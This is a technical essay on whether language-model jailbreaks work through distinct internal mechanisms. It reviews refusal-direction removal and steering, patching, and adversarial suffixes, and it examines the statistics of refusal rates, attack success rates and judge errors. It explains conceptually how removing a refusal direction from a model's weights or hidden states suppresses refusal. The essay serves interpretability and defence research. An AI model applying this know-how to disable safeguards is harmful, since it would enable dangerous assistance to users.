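# Inferring Distinct Mechanisms Behind Language-Model Jailbreaks: Hidden States versus Refusal Rates

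## How a model refuses, and what it means for two attacks to work differently

A jailbreak is a way of getting a language model to comply with a request that it would normally refuse. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with, say, malware or weapons, but users and researchers have found many attack routes, or ways around that training. Some disguise the request, some alter the numbers the model computes while it runs, and some retrain the model. Researchers mostly compare attack routes by their results, using either the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that the model declines) or the attack success rate, or ASR (the share of attempts that a judge scores as producing the harmful output).

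Two attacks can lower the refusal rate by the same amount and still do different things inside the model. This matters for defence because a fix for one may not affect the other. Telling them apart is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Most work on refusal uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they are the only models whose internal computation outsiders can read and change.

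### From a request to a refusal

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to forge a doctor's prescription. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and places them in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's answer starts. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (a few thousand in a model with 8 billion parameters), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to every vector and adds the update to that vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

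Layers also move information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. The post-instruction tokens are the template markers between the end of the request and the start of the answer, so they all have access to the whole request. The request's last token does too, but it varies between requests, whereas the markers are the same for every request. Any difference in the markers' hidden states between the forged prescription and a pancake recipe must therefore come from the request.

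The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the hidden state at the last token position. A first token such as "I" often opens a refusal ("I cannot help with that"), while "Here" more often opens an answer. The model appends the chosen token and repeats the computation, and it can still switch between refusing and answering some words later. A response that doesn't refuse can also be evasive or useless, so it isn't necessarily harmful compliance, which means giving the harmful help requested.

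### The refusal direction

Much of the later research starts from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They treated each hidden state as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions and looked for one direction in that space that controls whether the model refuses. To get candidates they used difference-in-means. They ran the model on a set $H$ of harmful instructions and a set $B$ of harmless ones, recorded the hidden state $h(x)$ for each instruction $x$ at one layer and one post-instruction token, and subtracted one average from the other:

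$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

This gives one vector $r$ for each combination of layer and post-instruction token. For each model they kept one vector, chosen on separate validation prompts by how well it switched refusal off and on without disturbing the model's other behaviour.

Dividing $r$ by its length gives a vector $\hat{r}$ of length one, which carries only the direction. The projection of a hidden state onto it, $\hat{r}^\top h$, is a single number: how far the hidden state extends along that direction. Two interventions follow. Removal subtracts that component and leaves everything at right angles to it alone, and addition pushes the hidden state along the direction:

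$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - (\hat{r}^\top h)\,\hat{r} \qquad\qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + r$$

In a two-dimensional toy example with $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4)$, the projection of $h$ onto $\hat{r}$ is 3, and subtracting that component leaves $(0, 4)$.

Arditi and colleagues applied both interventions to 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding the direction at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. Removal did not broadly damage the models, since scores on most general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, though scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions,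 fell consistently.

Together, the two interventions make a good case that this direction lies on the causal path to refusal in those models, but they leave its meaning rather open. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of removing or adding the vector, and the paper acknowledges that the vector might represent something like harm or danger. The method leaves room for that reading because it subtracts averages taken from harmful and harmless requests, which differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same subtraction on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B but sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them, so two vectors with the same name can come from different contrasts. Later work, reviewed in *Minionese* (2026), extracts a harmfulness direction separately from the refusal direction, and *There Is More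 to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that refusal has only one direction.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

Besides removal, four tools come up again and again in this research.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from hidden states. If it predicts well on new prompts, the hidden states contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports a case in which an instruction forced the model to withhold an answer. A linear probe recovered the answer every time from the same token at which the model never gave it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what might be causal.

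Steering means adding a fixed vector to hidden states during a run, as Arditi and colleagues did when they induced refusals. If the output changes, the model's later layers respond to that vector. But steering an unattacked model cannot show whether a given attack acts through the same vector.

Restoration means running the model under attack while setting one internal quantity back to its value without the attack. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) does this for requests wrapped in a role-play. It adds back an estimate of what the role-play removed at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. If refusals return, that quantity contributes to refusal under role-play.

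Patching replaces hidden states in one run of a model with those from another. In the example in *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one hidden state copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that hidden state was sufficient to carry the difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) also patches between two models on the same input, which is useful for comparing an original model with a retrained one.

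*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying a component's activations from a normal run into a disrupted one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas copying them from the disrupted run into the normal one tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. Suppose a model refuses only when two components are both active, and an attack silences both. Restoring just one brings no refusals back, although both matter. If instead either component is enough, silencing one in a normal run changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither plays a part.

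### Where an attacker intervenes

Attack routes fall into three classes, according to what the attacker changes. Prompt routes change the text, for instance by wrapping the request in a story, translating it or appending a string to it. Hidden-state routes alter the model's internal vectors as it runs, without changing the text. Weight routes change the model's parameters, through further training or direct editing, so that it complies with a plainly worded harmful request. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite for testing how well safety training survives tampering, covers attacks on both weights and internal representations.

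These classes describe the attacker's access, which is a poor guide to mechanism. Arditi and colleagues show that editing a model's weights to remove the refusal direction permanently is mathematically equivalent to removing it from the hidden states during the run, so a weight attack and a hidden-state attack can share one mechanism. They also examined a prompt attack on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Appending an adversarial suffix, a string found by an optimisation procedure, reduced the hidden states' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings left it high. This is a correlation from one suffix-type attack on one model, but it suggests that changing the text can affect the same internal variable as a direct edit.

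### What counts as a mechanism

Claiming that two attacks have different mechanisms requires a stricter definition of "mechanism" than the loose one in common use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) accept an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four criteria, which they set out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the system around it. If a provider's separate filter blocks the forged-prescription request before the model reads it, the filter explains why the user got no answer but not how the model refuses. The explanation must also be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the model. "The story fools the model" may help someone guess which prompts will work, but it is a rule of thumb until it refers to some hidden state or component.

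Under the causal-mechanistic criterion, an explanation must give a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with statistical relevance, where one thing merely changes the probability of another, as temperature predicts ice cream sales. A probe that separates successful from failed jailbreaks shows statistical relevance. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, which their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), defines as yielding testable predictions. For example, if role-play works by lowering the projection onto the refusal direction, then restoring the projection should bring refusals back. If it does not, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

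Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the model, while explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. Refusal rates alone can test only behavioural faithfulness, because different steps can lead to the same answer.

The same paper adapts three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether a single internal variable, such as a direction, represents a property. The hidden states must carry information about the property; the model must use that information, so that removing it changes performance; and an intervention must be able to make the model misrepresent the property. The refusal direction does well on the first two tests, but the third is harder to judge. Adding the direction makes a model refuse a harmless request, but the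 model may refuse because it now treats the request as harmful, or it may refuse without any such change, and the refusal looks the same either way.

An explanation can meet all four criteria and still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and reached apparently valid mechanistic explanations that contradicted each other. If this can happen with a small network on a well-defined task, one plausible account of how a jailbreak works does not rule out others.

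### Four things that "work differently" can mean

In the loosest sense, two attacks work differently if their input text differs. A role-play and a translation into another language are different prompts, and a catalogue of attacks may reasonably list them separately, but we can't infer anything from this about what happens inside the model.

Two jailbreaks that use different prompts will almost certainly produce different hidden states, because the model computes those states from the tokens. Finding a difference is therefore weaker evidence of distinct mechanisms than it sounds. A probe that distinguishes role-play prompts from translated ones may be detecting the language, the length or the presence of a fictional character. The model could represent all of these without any of them affecting whether it refuses.

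Two attacks can also differ only in how much they change one internal variable. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection onto its refusal direction exceeds 5, and a harmful request normally gives 9. One attack lowers the projection to 4 and another lowers it to 0. The model complies in both cases, but a probe could easily tell the two apart. Even an intervention could mislead, because steering that adds 2 to the projection restores refusal under the weaker attack (4 + 2 = 6) but not under the stronger one (0 + 2 = 2). Yet both attacks act on the same variable, and setting it back to 9 would undo either of them.

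Two attacks work by distinct mechanisms only if they differ in which variables they change on the causal path to refusal. Suppose the invented model first registers how harmful a request is, and this harmfulness variable then drives the projection onto the refusal direction. One attack could lower the harmfulness variable, which would lower the projection in turn. Another could leave the harmfulness variable high and lower the projection directly. Both attacks could produce the same refusal rates and the same projections. But restoring the harmfulness variable would bring refusals back under the first attack and have no effect under the second, which never changed that variable.

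## What refusal rates can and cannot show

### Three routes to one refusal rate

Anyone who only counted refusals could not tell those two invented attacks apart. A slightly fuller model shows how general the problem is. Suppose a request produces a harm signal $s$ inside the model, and the model converts it into a refusal signal $r = g \cdot s$, where the gain $g$ sets how strongly harm feeds into refusal. Answers vary from one run to the next, so add random noise to $r$, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The model refuses if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. The probability of refusal is then

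$$P(\text{refuse}) = \Phi(g s - t)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. With $s = 4$, $g = 1$ and $t = 2$, the model refuses 97.7% of the time. Now let three attack routes each change one variable.

| | $s$ | $g$ | $r$ | $t$ | $r - t$ | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 97.7% |
| Route A: weaker harm signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 15.9% |
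| Route B: lower gain | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 15.9% |
| Route C: higher threshold | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 15.9% |

Under route A, the model's internal signal that the request is harmful is very weak. Under route B, that harm signal is at full strength but has little effect on the refusal signal. Under route C, both signals are normal, but it takes a stronger refusal signal to trigger a refusal.

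The three mechanisms are distinct, but the refusal rate depends only on $r - t$. A researcher who knew the exact rate could infer only that $r - t = -1$, not which mechanism produced it. Measuring $r$ as well would identify route C but would not separate A from B. Resetting the variables to normal one at a time would separate all three. Real models have many more variables, so presumably many more mechanisms can produce the same rate.

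Unequal refusal rates are no better as evidence that the mechanisms differ. If route A lowers $s$ to 2 instead of 1, the model refuses 50% of the time instead of 15.9%, although the mechanism is the same.

### When two refusal rates count as equal

The worked model gives exact rates, but researchers have to estimate theirs from a limited number of prompts. Suppose they test two attacks on 100 prompts each and both leave about 16% refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends on either side by

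$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.16 \times 0.84}{100}} \approx 0.10$$

so the true rates could plausibly differ by 10 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to 3 points takes about 1,150 prompts per attack. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 400.

A test that finds "no significant difference" between two attacks is not evidence that their rates are equal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on whether compressed models perform as well as the originals, points out that a small enough evaluation cannot detect any difference. The usual remedy is an equivalence test. The researcher sets a margin in advance and tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction, using one test for each. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

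This test is hard to pass with 100 prompts per attack. Observed refusal rates of 16% and 18% would fail even with a margin of 10 points, because the confidence interval for the difference would extend to almost 11. With a margin of 3 points, two attacks with true rates of 16% would need about 2,560 prompts each to have an 80% chance of passing. These figures assume a separate set of prompts for each attack. If both attacks use the same prompts, a paired test will usually need fewer. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a paired test to control for variation between test items.

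The choice of equivalence margin needs to be justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test at 3 and 7 points to check whether the choice affected the result. With enough data, two rates can also differ significantly and still be equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found a statistically significant difference between the languages for four models, but it was at most 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's margin of 10.

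Large differences between attacks can be hard to see when refusal rates are near 0% or 100%. In the worked model, an attack that brings $r - t$ down to −3 leaves a refusal rate of 0.13%, and one that brings it down to −6 leaves about one refusal in a billion. On 100 prompts, both would probably show no refusals, although the second attack is far stronger. This floor effect matters for altered models such as those in *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), some of which comply with nearly every harmful request. Comparing attacks at strengths that leave some refusals makes differences easier to detect.

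### What an attack success rate measures

Even with unlimited data, two attack success rates may not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat an observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest and what the attacker may do. They argue that a meaningful comparison requires both conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that the observed rates measure those probabilities accurately. They restrict the argument to attacks through prompts and sampling settings, since attacks that need access to a model's weights require a different setup.

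Their analogy for a failure of coherence is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. No sample size would rescue that comparison. They find the same fault in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 89% for an attack that varies how the model samples its answers and 31% for an optimised suffix, both on Llama 2 13B Chat. The suffix attack got one response per request. The sampling attack got 392 and counted as successful if the response that a scoring model picked out succeeded. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

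$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

so a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance over 392 attempts. The two percentages came from different aggregation rules, the rules for turning individual responses into one verdict per request, and they don't show which attack is more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings to see how much the settings themselves contributed. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the ASR for a single response stayed at about 20% under all but the few most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness.

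As sampling became more random, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the requests that gained a small chance became more likely to succeed at least once in 49 attempts. The average did not stay flat on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, where the single-response ASR rose more clearly with randomness.

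Attacks that work through different mechanisms could have the same single-response ASR. For example, one attack might always succeed on 20 of 100 requests and never on the rest, while another has a 20% chance on every request. Both have a single-response ASR of 20%, but over 49 attempts per request, the first still succeeds on only 20 requests, while the second succeeds at least once on practically all of them. The first pattern might come from an attack that switches off refusal for certain topics, and the second from one that weakens refusal a little everywhere. *The Great Pretender* (2026) adapts a method that describes the spread of success probabilities with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and uses it to predict the ASR for a larger number of attempts.

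Repeating a request can also produce success without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 highly random responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a reported ASR may depend heavily on the number of attempts. Hidden states at the post-instruction tokens cannot explain why one attempt with an identical prompt succeeded and another failed, because they are the same every time, apart from small numerical errors.

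Changing how many attempts each attack gets can even reverse their ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two prompt attacks on Vicuna-7B with 50 requests. Repeated rewriting scored 64% and a fictional scenario scored 32%. After they gave rewriting fewer attempts and a narrower search, and gave the fictional scenario more attempts, rewriting scored 16% and the fictional scenario scored 66%. They did not repeat the whole experiment, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

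### Not refusing is not the same as helping

Keyword matching, a simple way to score jailbreaks, counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrases such as "I cannot". This measures only the absence of a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B and scored them with keyword matching, a trained classifier, and a larger language model that judged how specific and convincing each answer was. The attack that translated requests into languages with little training data scored 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the language-model judge. It ranked first under keyword matching and last under the language-model judge.

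Their inspection of the responses suggests why. Of Vicuna's 50 final responses, 31 merely translated the request back into English, apparently because the model treated translation as the task. In many cases, then, the model may not have processed the text as a request for harmful help at all. A researcher who counted only refusals would still find the attack extremely effective, and might look for the mechanism by which it disables refusal. Two attacks with equal refusal rates can therefore differ in something more basic than their mechanisms, because one of them may produce hardly any harmful help.

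Nguyen and colleagues did not find that one judge was consistently stricter than another. The fictional-scenario attack had no successes on any model when scored by the trained classifier, but it had a 37.3% success rate when scored by the language-model judge. Without independent human labels for each response, nobody can tell which judge was wrong.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how judge errors distort a comparison. Let $\alpha$ be the true probability of success. A judge correctly flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the failures. For single responses, the expected ASR is

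$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true success probability of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. Those figures follow if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. With the same error rates, true success probabilities of 50% on the first system and about 27% on the second would both give an expected ASR of 46%. The formula also applies to two attacks on one model, so the judge's errors could make attacks with different true success probabilities appear tied.

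Judges' error rates probably vary by attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that nonsensical suffixes may lead models to give confused or invented answers, which common judges then mistake for successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supports the more general concern that judges count failed attacks as successes. It reports 6,642 human labels for responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, from four open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases (the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped).

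The same paper then tested other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so that guessing would be right half the time. On plainly worded requests, one widely used judge was right for 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These were hard cases because a judge had already flagged all of them as harmful, and accuracy would probably be higher on a full set of responses. Judge errors still affected how attacks ranked. In one comparison, an attack that generates many responses and keeps the most harmful-looking one had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. That correction removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed, so the corrected rates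 are not exact either.

The validity of a refusal rate also depends on the requests used to measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from one benchmark with the usage policy they supposedly violated. Answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt and clearly would not for two, while the other seven were borderline. If a set contains many requests that the model would answer without an attack, two attacks will have similar success rates partly because neither had a refusal to overcome on those requests.

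### Which prompts, what kind of answer, and in what context

A researcher can get more from the same outputs by checking which prompts each attack succeeds on. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a measure of this kind to find out whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. Two systems with high accuracy will agree on most items by chance, so the measure corrects for that:

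$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which the two systems have the same outcome, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their outcomes were independent. Suppose two attacks each leave 16 refusals on the same 100 prompts. If the outcomes were independent, they would be expected to match on 73% of prompts. If the model refuses the same 16 prompts under both attacks, $\kappa$ is 1. If the two sets of refused prompts share only 10, $\kappa$ is about 0.55, and if they share none, it is about −0.19.

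Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since two sorting algorithms can produce identical output by different steps. With jailbreaks, low consistency is also ambiguous. In the worked model, every request has the same harm signal, so noise alone determines which requests the model refuses. Two runs of route A would agree only as often as chance predicts ($\kappa$ of about 0), even though the attack is the same. A fair test would run each attack several times and check whether two attacks agree with each other less than each agrees with its own repeats.

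The same caution applies to Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, which tested three variants of an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt. On Mistral-7B, with the fewest attempts allowed, the variants succeeded on 17%, 19% and 24% of 100 prompts, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. They conclude that the variants are complementary and jailbreak different prompts. A defender who relied on the best variant's rate would therefore underestimate the danger by half. But the result is weak evidence that the variants work by different mechanisms, because three independent attacks with those success rates would together reach 49% of prompts, and so would three runs of a single attack with a 20% chance on every prompt. With the most attempts allowed, the variants together reached 88%, compared with the 93% expected if they were independent,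 so if anything they tended to succeed on the same prompts.

A success rate can count partial and full compliance as the same outcome. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. An attack that always gets hedged, incomplete answers and one that always gets full answers would both have a 100% success rate under that threshold. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) similarly counts "partially successful" as successful when it reduces human labels to two categories.

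Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sorted responses into six categories, including requests for clarification and safe alternatives to what the user asked for. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, for 13 models. Prompts that encouraged clarifying questions raised the share of such answers from 32.3% to 47.4%. They note that other evaluations often score these answers as refusals, although asking what the user means is different from declining. But finer categories are harder to apply reliably. A human rater agreed with their automatic labels on 72 of 105 responses, with most disagreements over safe help. Different kinds of answer also don't imply different mechanisms, since a role-play prompt may well get a story simply because it asked for one.

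Including harmless requests makes it possible to separate a model's general willingness to refuse from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth do this with signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the refusal rate on unsafe requests, $F$ the refusal rate on safe ones, and $z$ the inverse of $\Phi$. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

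A higher $d'$ means that refusals separate the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily. System prompts mainly changed $c$, which was 0.553 under prompts that encouraged direct answers and 0.302 under prompts that encouraged refusal. It was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. The ten open-weight models were tested on 850 requests each, but the three proprietary ones on only 28 to 30. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that $d'$ describes refusal behaviour and doesn't directly measure whether a model recognises harm.

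The worked model shows why that caution is necessary. If harmless requests have a harm signal of 0 that no route changes, $d'$ is 4 without an attack, stays at 4 under route C, and falls to 1 under both routes A and B. So $d'$ could in principle identify the raised threshold of route C, but it could not distinguish a model that fails to register harm from one that registers it and doesn't act on it. Even identifying route C would be impractical, because the model would refuse a harmless request only about three times in ten million, far too rarely for any realistic test to measure.

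Changing the context during an attack can help separate the three routes, depending on what the context changes. Suppose a researcher adds a system prompt that makes the model more likely to refuse, lowering $t$ by 2. The refusal rate rises to 84.1% under all three routes, so the test cannot separate them. Judging by Gupta and Tanwisuth's results, system prompts mostly produce roughly this kind of change.

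Varying how harmful the requests are is more informative. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models decide to act, gives each question an evidence score and plots the model's response rate against it. The slope of the curve corresponds to $d'$, and the crossover point corresponds to $c$. In the worked model, a more harmful request with $s = 8$ would be refused 50% of the time under route B, because the low gain flattens the curve, but 99.9% of the time under route C, which only shifts it. Route A could match either of them. If it cuts every harm signal to a quarter, its curve is identical to route B's, and if it subtracts 3 from every harm signal, its curve is identical to route C's. Both versions of route A turn a signal of 4 into 1, and refusal rates for any number of requests could not distinguish either version from the route it matches without a separate measurement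 of the harm signal.

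## Whether findings from one kind of attack carry over to another

Researchers have to look at hidden states to distinguish mechanisms that produce the same refusals, and they commonly do this with a transfer test. They learn a steering vector or a probe, usually, from the hidden states under one family of attacks and apply it to another family. They infer that the two families share a mechanism if it still works, and that the mechanisms are distinct if it fails.

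Two studies with overlapping collections of attacks tested whether findings from one type of attack carry over to others, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that a vector from one type of attack stops most other types, and suggested a common mechanism. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on some attacks often fail on others, and concluded that the mechanisms are distinct. The two results are compatible, and neither inference is reliable.

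### Vectors that stop other attacks

Ball and colleagues start from pairs of prompts. Each pair contains a harmful request $x$ on its own and the same request wrapped in an attack of type $j$, written $x_j$. The jailbreak vector for that type is the average difference between the two hidden states, taken at one layer and at the last token of the instruction:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h(x_j) - h(x)\big]$$

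Here $D$ is the set of requests. The researchers then ran the model on attacks that had already succeeded, including attacks of other types, and subtracted $v_j$ from the hidden states at a middle layer. If subtracting $v_j$ also stops attacks of type $k$, the two types of attack presumably shift the hidden states in a similar way.

The first version of the study, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), has the same title and authors (Rimsky later published as Panickssery). It tested 24 types of attack and 352 harmful requests on one model, Vicuna 13B. In a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the shifts grouped by the attacks' meaning. Attacks that impose rules of style sat together, as did attacks that give the model an unscrupulous persona, with fictional framings nearby. A mixed group included requests for an encyclopaedia article or a particular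 data format. The paper acknowledges that this grouping need not reflect different processes, since prompts with different meanings could trigger the same one.

The vectors nevertheless worked across these groups. The researchers took 20 successful attempts for each of the 12 most effective attack types and subtracted each vector in turn. With ten of the twelve vectors, no more than 15% of the attempts of any type still succeeded. The weakest vector, from the encyclopaedia framing, left success rates of 0 to 5% for the four attacks in its own group, but 5 to 35% for the other eight. This is some evidence of partly separate mechanisms, although with 20 attempts per type, one answer changes the rate by five percentage points. The researchers also scaled all vectors to the same length, which could explain the difference, because a vector that mostly encodes a change of format would then have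 a smaller component that restores refusal for other attacks.

### From diverse processes to a common mechanism

The abstract of that first version said that effective jailbreaks may work through similar mechanisms, because the vectors transferred, but its introduction suggested different mechanisms and its conclusion said that jailbreaks "operate through diverse processes". The argument for diversity came from a separate measurement, the similarity between hidden states and a harmfulness direction. This direction was the average difference in hidden states between harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. Most of the effective attacks lowered the similarity considerably. But the encyclopaedia framing succeeded 67% of the time while often leaving the similarity fairly high, and two attacks that garble the spelling lowered it drastically but succeeded less than 20% of the time, perhaps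 because the model did not understand the text.

In the 2026 version, the common mechanism is the main claim, and the clustering is no longer in the main text. Ball and colleagues still say that suppressing harmfulness is not the only component of a successful jailbreak. They expanded their tests to seven models and 26 attack types, including suffixes optimised for a particular prompt and model. They also repeated the steering after removing the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector. The table gives the average share of initially successful attempts that still succeeded after steering.

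| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

The averages include attempts of the vector's own type. They cover 240 to 280 attempts on each of the first four models but only 37 to 50 on the Llama models, where most attacks failed. The paper's third column gives the same mean and standard deviation for the last two models, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

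On six of the seven models, removing the harmfulness component took away much of the vectors' effect, though they still worked better than a random vector. On MPT 7B, removing it made almost no difference. The vectors transferred on that model too, so what they share there is apparently not this harmfulness direction. Even on the other six models, the direction's name doesn't establish what it represents, since adding it made models refuse harmless questions. The same was true of the refusal direction's name.

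### Why a vector can transfer between distinct mechanisms

Similarity between the vectors is weaker evidence than their effect on answers. Ball and colleagues measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average between jailbreak vectors was 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. But every jailbreak vector subtracts the same plain requests, and this alone can make the vectors similar. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average hidden states under two unrelated attacks, $b$ is the average for the plain requests, and all three have length one and lie at right angles to one another. Then

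$$\cos(a_1 - b,\; a_2 - b) = \frac{b \cdot b}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The vectors are all computed by subtracting the same plain requests, but this shared baseline is unlikely to explain all of their similarity. The paper's control, a vector from translating the requests into Italian, has the same baseline but was markedly less similar to the others, and the translation rarely worked as an attack. Still, the size of a cosine similarity is little evidence by itself that attacks share a mechanism. Removing the harmfulness component made the vectors only slightly less similar but greatly reduced their power to stop attacks on most models, so much of what makes them similar is evidently not what makes them work.

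The steering results are harder to dismiss, but the Italian vector complicates them too. In the first version, Italian translation had an attack success rate of only 3.7% on Vicuna 13B. Yet subtracting its vector cut the average success rate of the twelve effective attacks to 38%, compared with 79% for a random vector. Ball and colleagues attribute this to computational noise. That may be right, but a random vector of the same length had much less effect. A vector from an attack that rarely works can evidently stop many attacks that do, so part of the transfer may have nothing to do with how jailbreaks succeed.

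Steering can also stop an attack by damaging the model's answers. In the 2026 version, jailbreak vectors mostly produced direct refusals, whereas random vectors sometimes produced answers that no longer addressed the question. This is evidence that the jailbreak vectors have a more specific effect than damage. However, subtracting them from Qwen1.5 14B, which stopped almost every attack, also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 16 percentage points. The Vicuna and MPT models lost at most 2.8 points, so damage is a less likely explanation for their results.

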